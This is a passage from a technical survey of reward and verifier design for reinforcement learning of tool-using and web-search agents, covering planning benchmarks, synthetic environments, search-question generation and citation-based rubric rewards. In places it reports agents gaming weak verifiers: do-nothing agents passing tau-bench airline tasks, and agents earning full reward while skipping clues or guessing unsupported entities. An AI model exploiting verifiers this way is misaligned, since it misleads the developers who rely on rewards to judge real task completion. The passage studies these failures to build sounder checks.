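| All 10, optimality 100, hygiene 100 | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.73) | 100 (+1.41) |

With the share-passed rule, training would make the second plan more likely even though it breaks a constraint, because its reward is above the group's average. The gated rule would make that plan less likely and would also favour the best plan over the merely acceptable one. If all four plans broke a constraint, the all-or-nothing rule would give no training signal.

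Some tasks also need a rule against doing nothing. In ERP-Bench's repair tasks, a supplier cancels or a production line fails, and the agent should fix the plan with as few changes as possible. An untouched plan has no changes, so it would get full marks for optimality. The verifier therefore gives zero for the whole task if the broken plan is still in place.

Across 15,000 trials, agents met every constraint 25.9% of the time and reached the best possible result 17.4% of the time. When they met every constraint, their average optimality score was 93.4, so most of the lost points came from broken constraints rather than expensive plans.

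### Training on trips

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares reward rules by training agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent queries a local travel database and writes an itinerary. A language model converts the itinerary into structured data. Code then checks "commonsense" constraints, such as not inventing places, and "hard" constraints, such as budgets and dietary needs.

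The researchers started with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on about 1,000 generated requests with four different rewards:

- *Dense* adds up the share of constraints met in each group, with bonuses for completing a group or the whole task.
- *Semi-sparse* keeps only the bonuses.
- *All-or-nothing* rewards only a fully correct trip.
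- *Staged* starts with the dense reward and moves to all-or-nothing during training.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test trips that met every constraint. It also gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks in which the agents searched Wikipedia.

| Reward | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
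| Before GRPO | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| All-or-nothing | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

Every reward produced large gains on trip planning. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from the staged reward and the largest from the dense one, and that an all-or-nothing reward is not enough. The last claim goes further than the evidence supports, because models trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored within 3.3 points of those trained with the best reward at every size, and with 1,000 test trips each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

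The initial fine-tuning probably made the all-or-nothing reward more effective. If the smallest model had a 6.9% chance of solving each trip request, 44% of its groups of eight would contain at least one success. For the 7B model, with a 19.7% chance, 83% would. Without fine-tuning, the models solved almost no requests, so nearly all groups would have given no training signal.

The mix of difficulty levels in the training requests mattered more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model scored 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, 45.3% after training on easy requests alone, and 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. DAPO's filter, which discards groups where all rewards are equal, raised the smallest model's score from 30.1% to 36.9% but did not help the two larger models.

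The choice of reward also affected transfer to question answering. The dense reward gave the 7B model its best score on trips but lowered its accuracy on questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. With the semi-sparse reward, accuracy rose slightly. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 requests raised the 3B model's success on trips from 49.9% to 50.8% but lowered its accuracy on questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. The agents may have learned behavior that suits TravelPlanner but not other search tasks.

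### Training on many synthetic environments

To test whether training in many different environments can produce a general tool-using agent, DeepSeek trained an early version of DeepSeek-V3.2 only on its synthetic planning and tool-use tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained only on search and coding tasks, showed no such improvement. The comparison is suggestive but not a clean experiment, because the two models came from separate training runs.

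*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) builds 10 environments with 1,078 tasks from written descriptions of tools. A language model designs a database, writes code for the tools, and identifies which tools can use the output of others. The system follows these links at random to create sequences of tool calls, then combines them into longer ones. It writes a task for each sequence and runs the calls to find out what the database should look like at the end.

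The reward is 1 if the agent's final database is identical to a reference state, whatever steps the agent took, and 0 otherwise. This exact comparison works for "cancel order 1042 and refund the card", but is too strict when several outcomes are equally good. In ERP-Bench, for example, two suppliers may offer the same product at the same price and delivery speed. Its verifier accepts an order from either one, while an exact comparison would reject one of them.

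Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a coded reward. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, the model improved from 26.3% to 76.3% on telecom tasks, from 58.8% to 74.8% on retail and from 58% to 62% on airlines. It also improved on ACEBench-zh, a Chinese benchmark with unfamiliar tools and a different tool-call format, although all the training data was in English. The reward was only partly responsible for these gains, because the researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful examples and let it keep its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, which helped by itself.

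Their tasks also included a simulated customer played by GPT-4.1. If this customer gave wrong information, the agent could do everything right and still leave the database in the wrong state. The researchers used a language model to identify such conversations and excluded them from the update. Without this step, the reward began to fall late in training.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, with 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. Their costs imply less than a dollar per environment, while SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a copy of a website at $20,000. For each task, code compares the database before and after the agent's work. In the main version, GPT-5 then reads the code's findings and the record of the agent's actions and makes the final decision.

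Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on 526 of the environments and tested on three benchmarks not used in training, including BFCLv3, which tests function calling, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

| Model | Verifier in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Code | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| 4B | Code and judge model | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
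| 8B | No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B | Code | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 8B | Code and judge model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B | Code | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| 14B | Code and judge model | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Training with both code and a judge model improved every score. Training with code alone improved function calling but made two of the three models worse on τ²-Bench. Training with a judge model that lacked the code's findings also produced lower scores than the combination on almost every test. The MCP-Universe results cover only 179 tasks, of which the 8B model solved 12 before training, 10 after training with code alone and 20 after training with both.

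Wang and colleagues attribute the combined verifier's advantage over code alone to false negatives in the code checks. A generated environment may time out or fail to save a change, and the code then rejects an agent that acted correctly. GPT-5 can recognise such cases from the record of the agent's actions. The combined verifier also gave a reward of 0.1 for partly completed tasks, which may explain some of its advantage. Using GPT-5 cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts, or roughly 0.2 cents per check.

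The number of environments mattered too. The 4B model became much worse when trained on 10 environments, improved with 100, and improved further with 526. AutoForge succeeded with 10, but it had more than 100 tasks per environment, compared with about six in the training set used here. Most of AutoForge's tests also used the same conversation format as its training. The number of tasks and their similarity to the test may therefore matter as much as the number of environments.

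### When the task and its verifier disagree

A generated task can fail because its parts describe slightly different problems. Rana and Ivanov call this *artifact drift*. The request might allow a hotel at exactly the budget limit while the verifier requires it to be below the limit, or the database might contain no hotel that satisfies the request. A mismatch can also make a task too easy. Agents that do nothing pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, because the verifier accepts empty responses.

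DeepSeek's repair step makes the solution and the verifier agree, but running them cannot show whether they match the written request. In the Hangzhou example, a hotel that costs exactly 500 yuan belongs to two price bands with different conditions, and a hotel under 200 yuan belongs to none. The verifier has to handle these hotels somehow, but the agent cannot tell how from the request.

Anchor prevents much of this by generating all the parts from one specification. Experts describe a type of business task, and an engineer writes it as a mathematical program with decisions, constraints and a goal. The system fills in quantities, prices and deadlines at random. A solver then either finds a provably best solution or rejects the combination. From the solved program, the system generates the request, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier, so a seven-day deadline is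 the same in all four.

Rana and Ivanov test the result in several ways. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and the reference solution should get full marks. Both held for all 300 tasks. A language model also checks the parts together for contradictions. No agent should meet every constraint and beat the solver's best result, because that would reveal an error in the program or the verifier. None did in 16,159 trials.

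This method needs expert time, but not for each task. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews, which produced 29 types of task. Generating 300 tasks from them took 11 minutes. If a check reveals a mistake, an engineer can correct the shared program and regenerate every affected task. But a mistake in the program can spread to all four parts, which will then be consistent with each other and still wrong about the business.

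*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) uses a looser method that does not need a solver. A language model first writes a blueprint that sets out the steps to the solution, the data required and the criteria for success. The system then builds the database and follows the blueprint's steps on it to calculate the correct answer. In one example, a manager asks whether some suppliers are "hitting the mark". The database shows that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the 90% target in a policy document. The system also adds misleading records, such as an 85% target for a different measure, and confirms that they do not change the answer.

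Their repair step shows how much apparent difficulty can come from faults in the tasks. The researchers classed a task as hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.3 over eight attempts. In one set of 350 generated tasks, 57% were hard. After three rounds of repairs, 280 tasks remained and 39% were hard. The number of hard tasks fell by about 90, from about 200 to 110, but only 70 tasks were removed, so at least about 20 stopped being hard after repair.

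Such faults are common in generated environments. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to inspect 100 environments they had generated. It found bugs in 74 and classified 14% of the tasks as impossible to complete. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, and environment errors occurred in about 4% of cases during training. A low success rate does not prove that a task is a useful challenge, so the developer also needs evidence that a correct solution exists and that the verifier accepts it.

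### Wishes that the checks leave out

Even a verifier that matches the request perfectly can only test what is in the submitted answer and the database. In the Hangzhou example, the answer lists a date, a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants for each day, but no trains or flights, so a plan could send the traveller to three distant cities on consecutive days and still get full marks. The tools provide transport and weather information, but nothing in the request requires the agent to use it. A traveller might also want a relaxed pace, a quiet neighbourhood or food that the children will eat.

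Developers can add some of these wishes as constraints, such as a limit on daily travel time, but others have no matching field in a database. Rana and Ivanov exclude tasks that depend on negotiation, persuasion or a manager's unwritten judgement. They also state the conditions more explicitly than many real employers would, because an agent needs to know the rules to be scored fairly. An agent trained on such explicit requests gets little practice at interpreting vague ones or asking for clarification.

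Leaving a desired behavior out of the reward can affect what an agent learns. Wang and colleagues' environments contain no tasks where the right response is to refuse, and their reward penalizes responses without a properly formatted tool call. After training, the 8B model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, while its other function-calling scores rose. The researchers suggest that the format reward caused this by always encouraging tool use. The 4B and 14B models' scores changed by less than half a point, so the effect was not consistent across model sizes.

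*DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the verifier, so the reward can cover more of a traveller's wishes, including those that are difficult to write as code. Its agent plans trips for an app from the Chinese transport company DiDi. The verifier, based on DeepSeek-R1, first uses written criteria to judge whether the itinerary is feasible in time and place and meets the user's requirements. If the itinerary fails, the reward is zero and checking stops, which saves computation. If it passes, the verifier compares it with the result of every tool call and gives a reward of 1 only if all the details agree. The reward therefore depends on the judge model interpreting both the itinerary and the criteria correctly.

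## Search questions built around a known answer

In a planning task, the developer controls the database, so a program can check every condition. A search agent works on the open web, where the relevant facts are spread across millions of pages that no program can query like a table. Developers usually avoid this problem by choosing the answer first. They pick an entity, such as a person or a film, collect facts about it, make the facts vaguer, and write a question that asks for the entity. The verifier then only has to compare the policy's answer with the chosen entity.

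Here is a small example that starts from the composer Ethel Smyth:

| Fact | Clue |
|---|---|
| Smyth was born in 1858 | "a composer born in the 1850s" |
| She went to prison in 1912 for breaking the window of Lewis Harcourt, a government minister | "jailed for breaking a politician's window" |
| New York's Metropolitan Opera staged her *Der Wald* in 1903, and no other opera by a woman until 2016 | "had an opera staged at a theatre that put on no other by a woman for over a century" |

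The question writer can work from a biography of Smyth alone. A solver has the harder task of identifying her from the clues, since no index lists composers who broke windows. Once someone suggests Smyth, a few lookups confirm all three clues. Many language models could answer this question from memory, so developers prefer more obscure entities.

### Questions written by people

BrowseComp made this kind of question popular. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for writing a Korean version. Its 300 hand-written questions come in two forms. In a *multi-hop* question, the solver must find one fact to look for the next. One example starts from a 2018 mock university entrance exam question about a poet's work and asks for the thirteenth poem in that poet's tenth collection. A *parallel* question lists independent conditions that together should fit only one answer.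 One asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title, and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times.

The main rules for annotators were:

- Start from a fact you have verified, and choose clues that each fit many possible answers.
- Require at least four steps or four conditions.
- Make sure that only one answer fits, and that it will not change. If a fact may change, put a date in the question.
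- Use public web pages with readable text. Logins, paid databases, PDFs, spreadsheets and images are not allowed.
- Avoid answers that have a page of their own, because a solver could find that page without following the clues.
- Do not use a language model to write the question.

Annotators also submitted the source pages and the expected steps, which the researchers checked by hand. Paid annotators earned about $60–70 for 10 to 15 questions, which took roughly four hours. That is $4–7 and 16 to 24 minutes per question, not counting the researchers' checks. Solving a question usually took people longer than writing one. Korean speakers with a search engine and 30 minutes per question solved only 1 of a sample of 30, while GPT-5.5 solved 15.

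Lee and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions from web pages, and kept 100 of 268. They rejected a question if its answer appeared directly in search results, if a model with the source page could not recover the answer, or if either of two smaller models could solve it by searching. The last filter can let through questions with wrong reference answers, because every solver appears to fail them and they look hard. Checking against the source page catches some of these cases, but it cannot reveal a second correct answer on another page.

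### DeepSeek's search tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a pipeline that deals with this side effect by checking the failed answers too. It produced 50,275 search tasks, more than half of the agent tasks in the report. Several agents based on the model do the work:

1. **Choose an entity.** The system samples little-known entities from a large collection of web pages.
2. **Write a question.** An agent explores the entity with search tools and turns what it finds into a question and answer. Settings control how deep and how wide it searches.
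3. **Try to answer it.** Several agents, with different versions of the model and different instructions, each propose an answer.
4. **Verify every answer.** Another agent uses search to check the reference answer and all the proposed answers, several times over. It keeps the question only if the reference answer is correct and every proposed answer is demonstrably wrong.

| Reference answer | Proposed answers | Result |
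|---|---|---|
| Correct | All wrong | Keep |
| Correct | At least one matches it | Discard as too easy |
| Correct | One is different but also correct | Discard as ambiguous |
| Wrong | Any | Discard |

DeepSeek does not discuss the ambiguous case, but the rule should remove it because the other answer is not wrong. This works only if at least one agent finds that answer. If each of four agents independently had a 10% chance of finding it, all four would miss it 66% of the time.

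The rule also favours very hard questions. With four independent attempts, a question that the agents solve half the time has a 6% chance of surviving, while one that they solve 5% of the time has an 81% chance. Many surviving questions may therefore produce GRPO groups in which every rollout fails, at least early in training. DeepSeek instead removed planning tasks that the model never solved.

### Cheaper generation and other filters

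In *ORBIT*, Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar dataset without paying for a model or a search service. A script on a 2018 laptop sent prompts to DeepSeek's free chat website, which has a search function. Over two to three months, the chatbot wrote 44,100 question-answer pairs, starting from the titles of Wikipedia pages.

The same chatbot then checked whether each answer met every part of its question, which left 27,100 pairs. Next, two other models read the web pages that the chatbot had cited and tried to answer the questions themselves. The researchers kept the 19,790 pairs for which at least one model reached the reference answer. They then examined 400 to 500 of the rejected pairs by hand and restored 210. If that sample was typical, the filter had rejected about 3,000 good questions. Rejecting a good question mainly wastes generation time, whereas keeping a bad one can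 give the policy wrong rewards.

One ORBIT question asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a phone's messaging app. It also gives clues about the director, the hero's faulty facial expression, a voice actor and the studio. The film is *The Emoji Movie*, and the answer is 86 minutes. ORBIT's questions have an average of 4.4 "reasoning steps", a figure that counts the statements needed to verify an answer. A solver may need fewer searches, because the setting alone is probably enough to identify this film.

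Thakur and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on equal parts of ORBIT and two older, easier datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It averaged 49.1% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 40.1% for the same model trained on the older datasets alone. Using more ORBIT questions and fewer easy ones lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 43.3% on a set of eight benchmarks. Small models seem to need some training questions they can already solve.

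Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, look for questions of medium difficulty. They first run a trained policy five times on each question in MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, and select the 10,000 with the lowest value of

average score − variance of the scores

The variance term gives questions that the policy answers unreliably a value near the bottom. A question that the policy gets fully right once in five attempts has an average of 0.2 and a sample variance of 0.2, so its value is 0, the same as a question it never gets right.

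Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a new question from the documents behind each selected question. It answers the new question twice, once with the correct documents and once with 40 documents from a simple keyword search. The new question is kept if the two answers are similar enough. Agreement shows that the search tool can find the evidence, although the policy will get only five documents per search. The check can miss a second correct answer, because the same model may give the same answer both times.

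Training on unfiltered questions gave worse results, and training on the synthetic questions alone produced no improvement. DeepSeek's filter selects questions that its agents fail, while Goel and colleagues' filter selects questions that a strong model can answer from noisy search results. Which filter works better depends on how strong the policy is.

### Scoring the answer

Once the question has a reference answer, the developer has to decide what counts as a match. *Exact match* gives 1 if the two answers are identical after minor clean-up, such as removing capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words:

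- precision = shared words / words in the policy's answer
- recall = shared words / words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Ethel Smyth" and the policy answers "Dame Ethel Smyth". Exact match gives 0. Two of the policy's three words are in the reference answer, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8.

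F1 is more forgiving here, but it measures shared words and not meaning. With ORBIT's answer of "86 minutes", a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one:

| Policy's answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 minutes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 86 | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 hour 26 minutes | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| 87 minutes | No | 0 | 0.50 |

A judge model can decide whether two answers mean the same thing. K-BrowseComp uses GPT-5.4-mini for this when testing agents. Such a judge should accept all three correct answers in the table and reject the wrong one, but it adds a model call to every check and can make mistakes.

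The reward can also cover the search itself. Goel and colleagues average exact match with *document recall*, the share of the necessary documents that the agent retrieved. An agent that finds three of four documents but answers wrongly gets (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375. However, an agent that finds all four and answers wrongly gets 0.5, the same as one that answers correctly from memory without finding any.

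The table compares their method with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only exact matches. It gives the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Test set | Search-R1 | New reward and training settings | With synthetic questions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| HotpotQA | 29.8 | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.8 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
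| CofCA | 18.4 | 35.8 | 45.5 |

Most of the improvement came before Goel and colleagues added the synthetic questions. They changed the reward at the same time as several settings that stabilize training, so the results do not show how much document recall helped.

### A direct test of exact match

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026) varies only the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, using a Wikipedia search tool and five rollouts per question. They ran three random seeds for each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for any answer in the right format.

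The table shows average exact match on seven benchmarks, using each run's best result within the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with minimum | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

Exact match was the worst reward for every seed, even though the test measured exact match. A likely reason is that a small model rarely gets an answer exactly right, so exact match leaves more groups tied at zero than F1 does. The researchers did not record how often groups were tied, so they could not confirm this.

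The policies trained on exact match also often failed to finish. On multi-hop questions, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a minimum. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the exact-match policies were the most accurate. Exact match gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so it does less to train the policy to stop searching and answer.

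The result may not hold for longer training or larger models. One exact-match run continued to 310 steps and improved from 24.9% to 31.8%, ahead of F1 with a minimum for the same seed. The paper also cites two studies of larger models, which disagree with each other. In one, F1 beat exact match at 7 billion parameters. In the other, with models of 3 billion parameters or more, policies trained on F1 stopped giving answers and did worse until a penalty corrected this. Even if the reward made no difference, exact match would come last for all three seeds 1 time in 27, and one reward or another would do so 1 time in 9.

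### Credit for individual searches

Under an outcome reward, every search in a rollout gets the same credit, and a wrong rollout that found half the evidence gets no more reward than one that found nothing. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026), Huang, Hou and colleagues tested several ways to reward the searches as well as the outcome.

They generated 14,000 questions from Wikipedia and the Wikidata database, and recorded which passages support each step. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The solver has to identify the monarch (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the dynasty (Pagan). In one rollout, a search found passages for the monarch and the dynasty but not the link to the father. The researchers compared three measures of progress:

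- *Coverage* counts every step with evidence, which gives 2/3.
- *Coverage with prerequisites* counts a step only if the earlier steps also have evidence, which gives 1/3.
- *Answer match* gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, even in an irrelevant passage.

They added each measure to training in two ways. The first gave the whole rollout a bonus equal to a quarter of its final progress score. The second compared searches at the same position, such as every second search, across the five rollouts for a question, and gave credit only to the words of the query. Suppose one of the five second searches finds evidence for one new step out of three, and the others find nothing new. The scores are 1/3 and four zeros, with a mean of 0.067 and a sample standard deviation of 0.149. Before scaling, the successful query gets +1.79 and the others get −0.45, even if all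 five final answers are wrong.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final-answer F1 averaged 51.3 on seven benchmarks. The coverage bonus for the whole rollout raised the average to 52.6, and coverage credit for individual queries raised it to 54.3. Requiring prerequisites for the per-query credit lowered the average from 54.3 to 53.0. An agent may find useful evidence out of order, and delayed credit can go to a different search from the one that found the evidence.

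Credit also worked better when it went to the right query. Shuffling the coverage credit among rollouts lowered the average score from 54.3 to 52.2. Surprisingly, breaking ties accounted for only a small part of the benefit. The model scored about 52.1 when only groups with tied answer scores received query credit, and about 54.0 when only the other groups did. Each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, so these scores don't isolate the effect of breaking ties.

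On 1,200 separate questions, query credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%. When the two agents found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good, so the training seems to have improved the agent's search for evidence more than its use of it. The gains are modest, and Huang and colleagues consulted the same seven benchmarks while developing the method.

### When a second answer is also correct

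All these answer rewards treat the reference answer as the only correct one. If the question about Smyth were just "Which composer of operas went to prison for political activity?", the Greek composer Mikis Theodorakis would also fit, because he wrote several operas and the military junta imprisoned him. A reward that compared answers with the reference would reject "Mikis Theodorakis", while a verifier that checked the conditions in the question would accept it.

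In training, this mistake pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If two of eight rollouts answer "Ethel Smyth", two answer "Mikis Theodorakis" and four are wrong, GRPO treats the two "Mikis Theodorakis" answers like the four wrong ones, even though they are correct. The policy learns to prefer the question writer's choice, although nothing in the question favors it. A judge that checks whether answers are equivalent does not help, because the two names refer to different people.

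Checking the conditions avoids this problem but requires several lookups for every rollout. Comparing answers avoids those lookups, but the developer has to establish beforehand that no other answer fits, which is much harder than confirming that one does. For K-BrowseComp's song question, a track list and the lyrics are enough to confirm the answer, but ruling out every other song would mean checking the fourth track of every album from 2025.

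In a closed database, a program can check that a question has only one answer. For their parallel questions, Huang and colleagues require each condition to match several entities in the selected data, and all conditions together to match exactly one. But the database may be incomplete, so another answer may exist in the real world. On the open web, developers can only look for other answers that fit. When a model gave a different answer to a K-BrowseComp question, the researchers checked whether that answer was also plausible and, if so, revised or removed the question.

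### Training without labelled answers

A system that chooses the answer before it writes the question can create training tasks without human-labelled answers. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) train one model to write questions and another, the solver, to answer them.

The writer starts from an existing question without its answer and proposes an entity of the type the question asks for. A program checks that the search tool can find pages about this entity, then looks for sentences that mention it together with another entity, and repeats this to build a chain. In one example, the chain runs from the film *Cinderella* to its director Kenneth Branagh, then to Belfast and Northern Ireland. The writer turns the chain into a question whose answer is *Cinderella*, and a program rejects questions that are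 malformed, reveal the answer or lack evidence.

The solver makes five attempts and gets a reward only for an exact match, with a higher reward for correct attempts that used fewer searches. The writer's reward depends on the share *a* of correct attempts:

writer's reward = 4*a*(1 − *a*)

This reward is 0 if all attempts fail or all succeed, 0.64 if one of five succeeds, and 0.96 if two do. Luo and colleagues also tried 1 − *a*, which is highest when every attempt fails. With that reward, all five attempts failed on 84% of the valid questions, compared with 44% with the formula above. They point out that failure on all five may mean that the reference answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous, not that the question is usefully hard.

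A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solver trained without labelled answers improved from 21.8% to 38.2% on seven benchmarks, while its average number of searches fell from 1.59 to 1.16. With a 3-billion-parameter question writer, the same solver still reached 36.0%. Even after training, only 42% of the writer's questions were valid, and 55% of those needed just one step.

The chain of evidence also does not make the answer unique. Branagh has directed many films, so a question about *Cinderella* needs details that rule out the others. The writer's reward can favour questions without such details. If two of five attempts answer *Cinderella* and the other three name another Branagh film that fits equally well, the solver is scored as right 40% of the time. The writer then gets 0.96, the highest reward possible with five attempts, even though all five answers were correct.

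## Checking each condition of a search question against sources

A search agent can earn the full outcome reward for a question while ignoring most of its clues. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give an example from their training data. The question starts with a foundation that raises money for three health organisations. One is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", in a city of stone buildings that was once a capital. The clues then lead through the city's bus terminal to a major highway, and on to a scenic road that used to be part of it. The question asks which body took over that road in the early 1970s.

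An agent trained with outcome rewards correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". It had found the highway and the road, but not the city, which is Kingston, Ontario. In its reasoning, the agent guessed "Ottawa", then concluded that citing a page about the transfer of the road was enough. The answer still matches the reference, so training makes this way of searching more likely.

The same agent did worse on a BrowseComp question about a spy who helped a journalist with research for a novel. It never identified the spy. Instead it named a well-known American journalist who writes espionage novels, and gave the journalist's nationality as "American" when the correct answer was "Australian".

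### How often agents leave conditions out

Systems often answer easier questions correctly from incomplete evidence. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, tested a retrieval system built on GPT-5-mini with 100 questions from HotpotQA. In 34 cases, the system answered correctly without retrieving all the passages that the dataset lists as necessary. In 26 of these, the answer appeared in a passage it retrieved. In the other eight, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text, so the model must have supplied it from memory.

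On harder questions, a partial match is more likely to be wrong. The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini live web search and 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and examined its 63 failures. In 33 of them, the model declined to answer because it found nothing that met every clue. In the other 30, it answered with an entity that met only some of the clues. All 30 wrong answers had at least one citation, so a verifier that only checked for a citation would have accepted them. An outcome reward would give zero to both the wrong answers and the honest refusals.

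An agent can also search for a condition without using the result. Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, studied this in 1,350 runs by five agents. They turned each run into a graph, with a node for each search query and an arrow wherever evidence from one query contributed to a later query or to the answer. They then measured how many of the question's conditions contributed to the answer:

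- *Direct constraint coverage* applies to questions with independent conditions. It is the share of conditions that appear in queries whose results directly support the answer.
- *Backbone constraint share* applies to questions in which one fact leads to the next. It is the share of conditions that the agent addresses along the longest path of evidence to the answer.

To test these measures, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct run scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong run by the same agent. Random scores would give 50%. On BrowseComp, backbone constraint share gave 76%, while counting the conditions mentioned anywhere in the run gave 46%. On WebWalker-Hard, a set of questions with independent conditions, direct coverage gave 68% and the simple count gave 57%.

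A run can have good coverage and still give a wrong answer, because the graph records whether a query used a condition, not whether the candidate met it. Sang and colleagues combined coverage with two other measures and examined 100 runs in which the combined score disagreed with the outcome. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. In one of these, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and kept gathering facts about him, even though some of the retrieved text contradicted the question.

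### Citation-aware rubric rewards

A better verifier would test whether sources confirm that the answer meets each condition. Zhang and colleagues' Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), from January 2026, do this. The agent has to end with an explanation that cites web pages, and a judge model compares the explanation with the text that the agent saw on those pages. The verifier therefore doesn't need to run new searches, which would make checking each condition resource-intensive.

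Before training, a language model splits each question into statements of a single fact, with placeholders for everything the solver has to identify. Condensed to five statements, the question about the road becomes:

1. Foundation A raises money for hospital B, whose name suggests "God's guesthouse".
2. Hospital B is in city C, a former capital.
3. The bus terminal in city C gives access to highway D.
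4. A scenic section of highway D became a separate road, E.
5. Oversight of road E passed to F, the answer, in the early 1970s.

The score is the share of all statements that pass three checks:

| Check | How it works | Evasion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The judge looks in the response for the name of every entity in the statement | Repeating a clue, such as "a historic city", without identifying anything |
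| Sources | The judge fills in the names and decides whether the cited pages fully support the statement | Inventing names or facts |
| Connection | A program keeps only statements that shared entities link to the answer | Satisfying a clue with an unrelated entity |

The score counts every statement in the question, so the agent also loses credit for statements it skips. The verifier reads at most 20 cited pages, so citing every page does not help.

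The agent that skipped Kingston would pass statements 4 and 5, because it named and cited the highway, the road and the commission. It named no city, hospital or foundation, so it would fail the other three and score 2/5.

Now suppose it had filled the gap with Quebec City, which also has a hospital called Hôtel-Dieu and was also once a capital. Sources could support statements 1 and 2, but statement 3 would fail because Highway 401 does not reach Quebec City. The program starts from the answer and follows shared entities from the commission to the road and then to the highway. Without statement 3, nothing connects the highway to the city, so statements 1 and 2 would not count either.

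The judge does not compare the intermediate names with stored ones, so the developer needs a reference only for the final answer.

### How the score enters training

The researchers combine this score with the outcome reward in a variant of GRPO called C-GRPO:

R = (1 − *a*)R₀ + *a*R₀Rᵣ

R₀ is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Rᵣ is the share of statements that pass, divided by the highest share in the group. The weight *a* is 0.3. If the best rollout in the group passes all five statements, the rewards are:

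- correct answer, 5 of 5 statements: 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0
- correct answer, 2 of 5 statements: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82
- wrong answer, any number of statements: 0

If the best-supported rollout passes only three statements, a rollout with a correct answer and two passing statements gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. The other rollouts are scored against the best-supported one even if its own answer is wrong.

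The effect of a 0.18 difference depends on the rest of the group. The table gives the advantages in two invented groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | Rollouts | Outcome reward only | C-GRPO |
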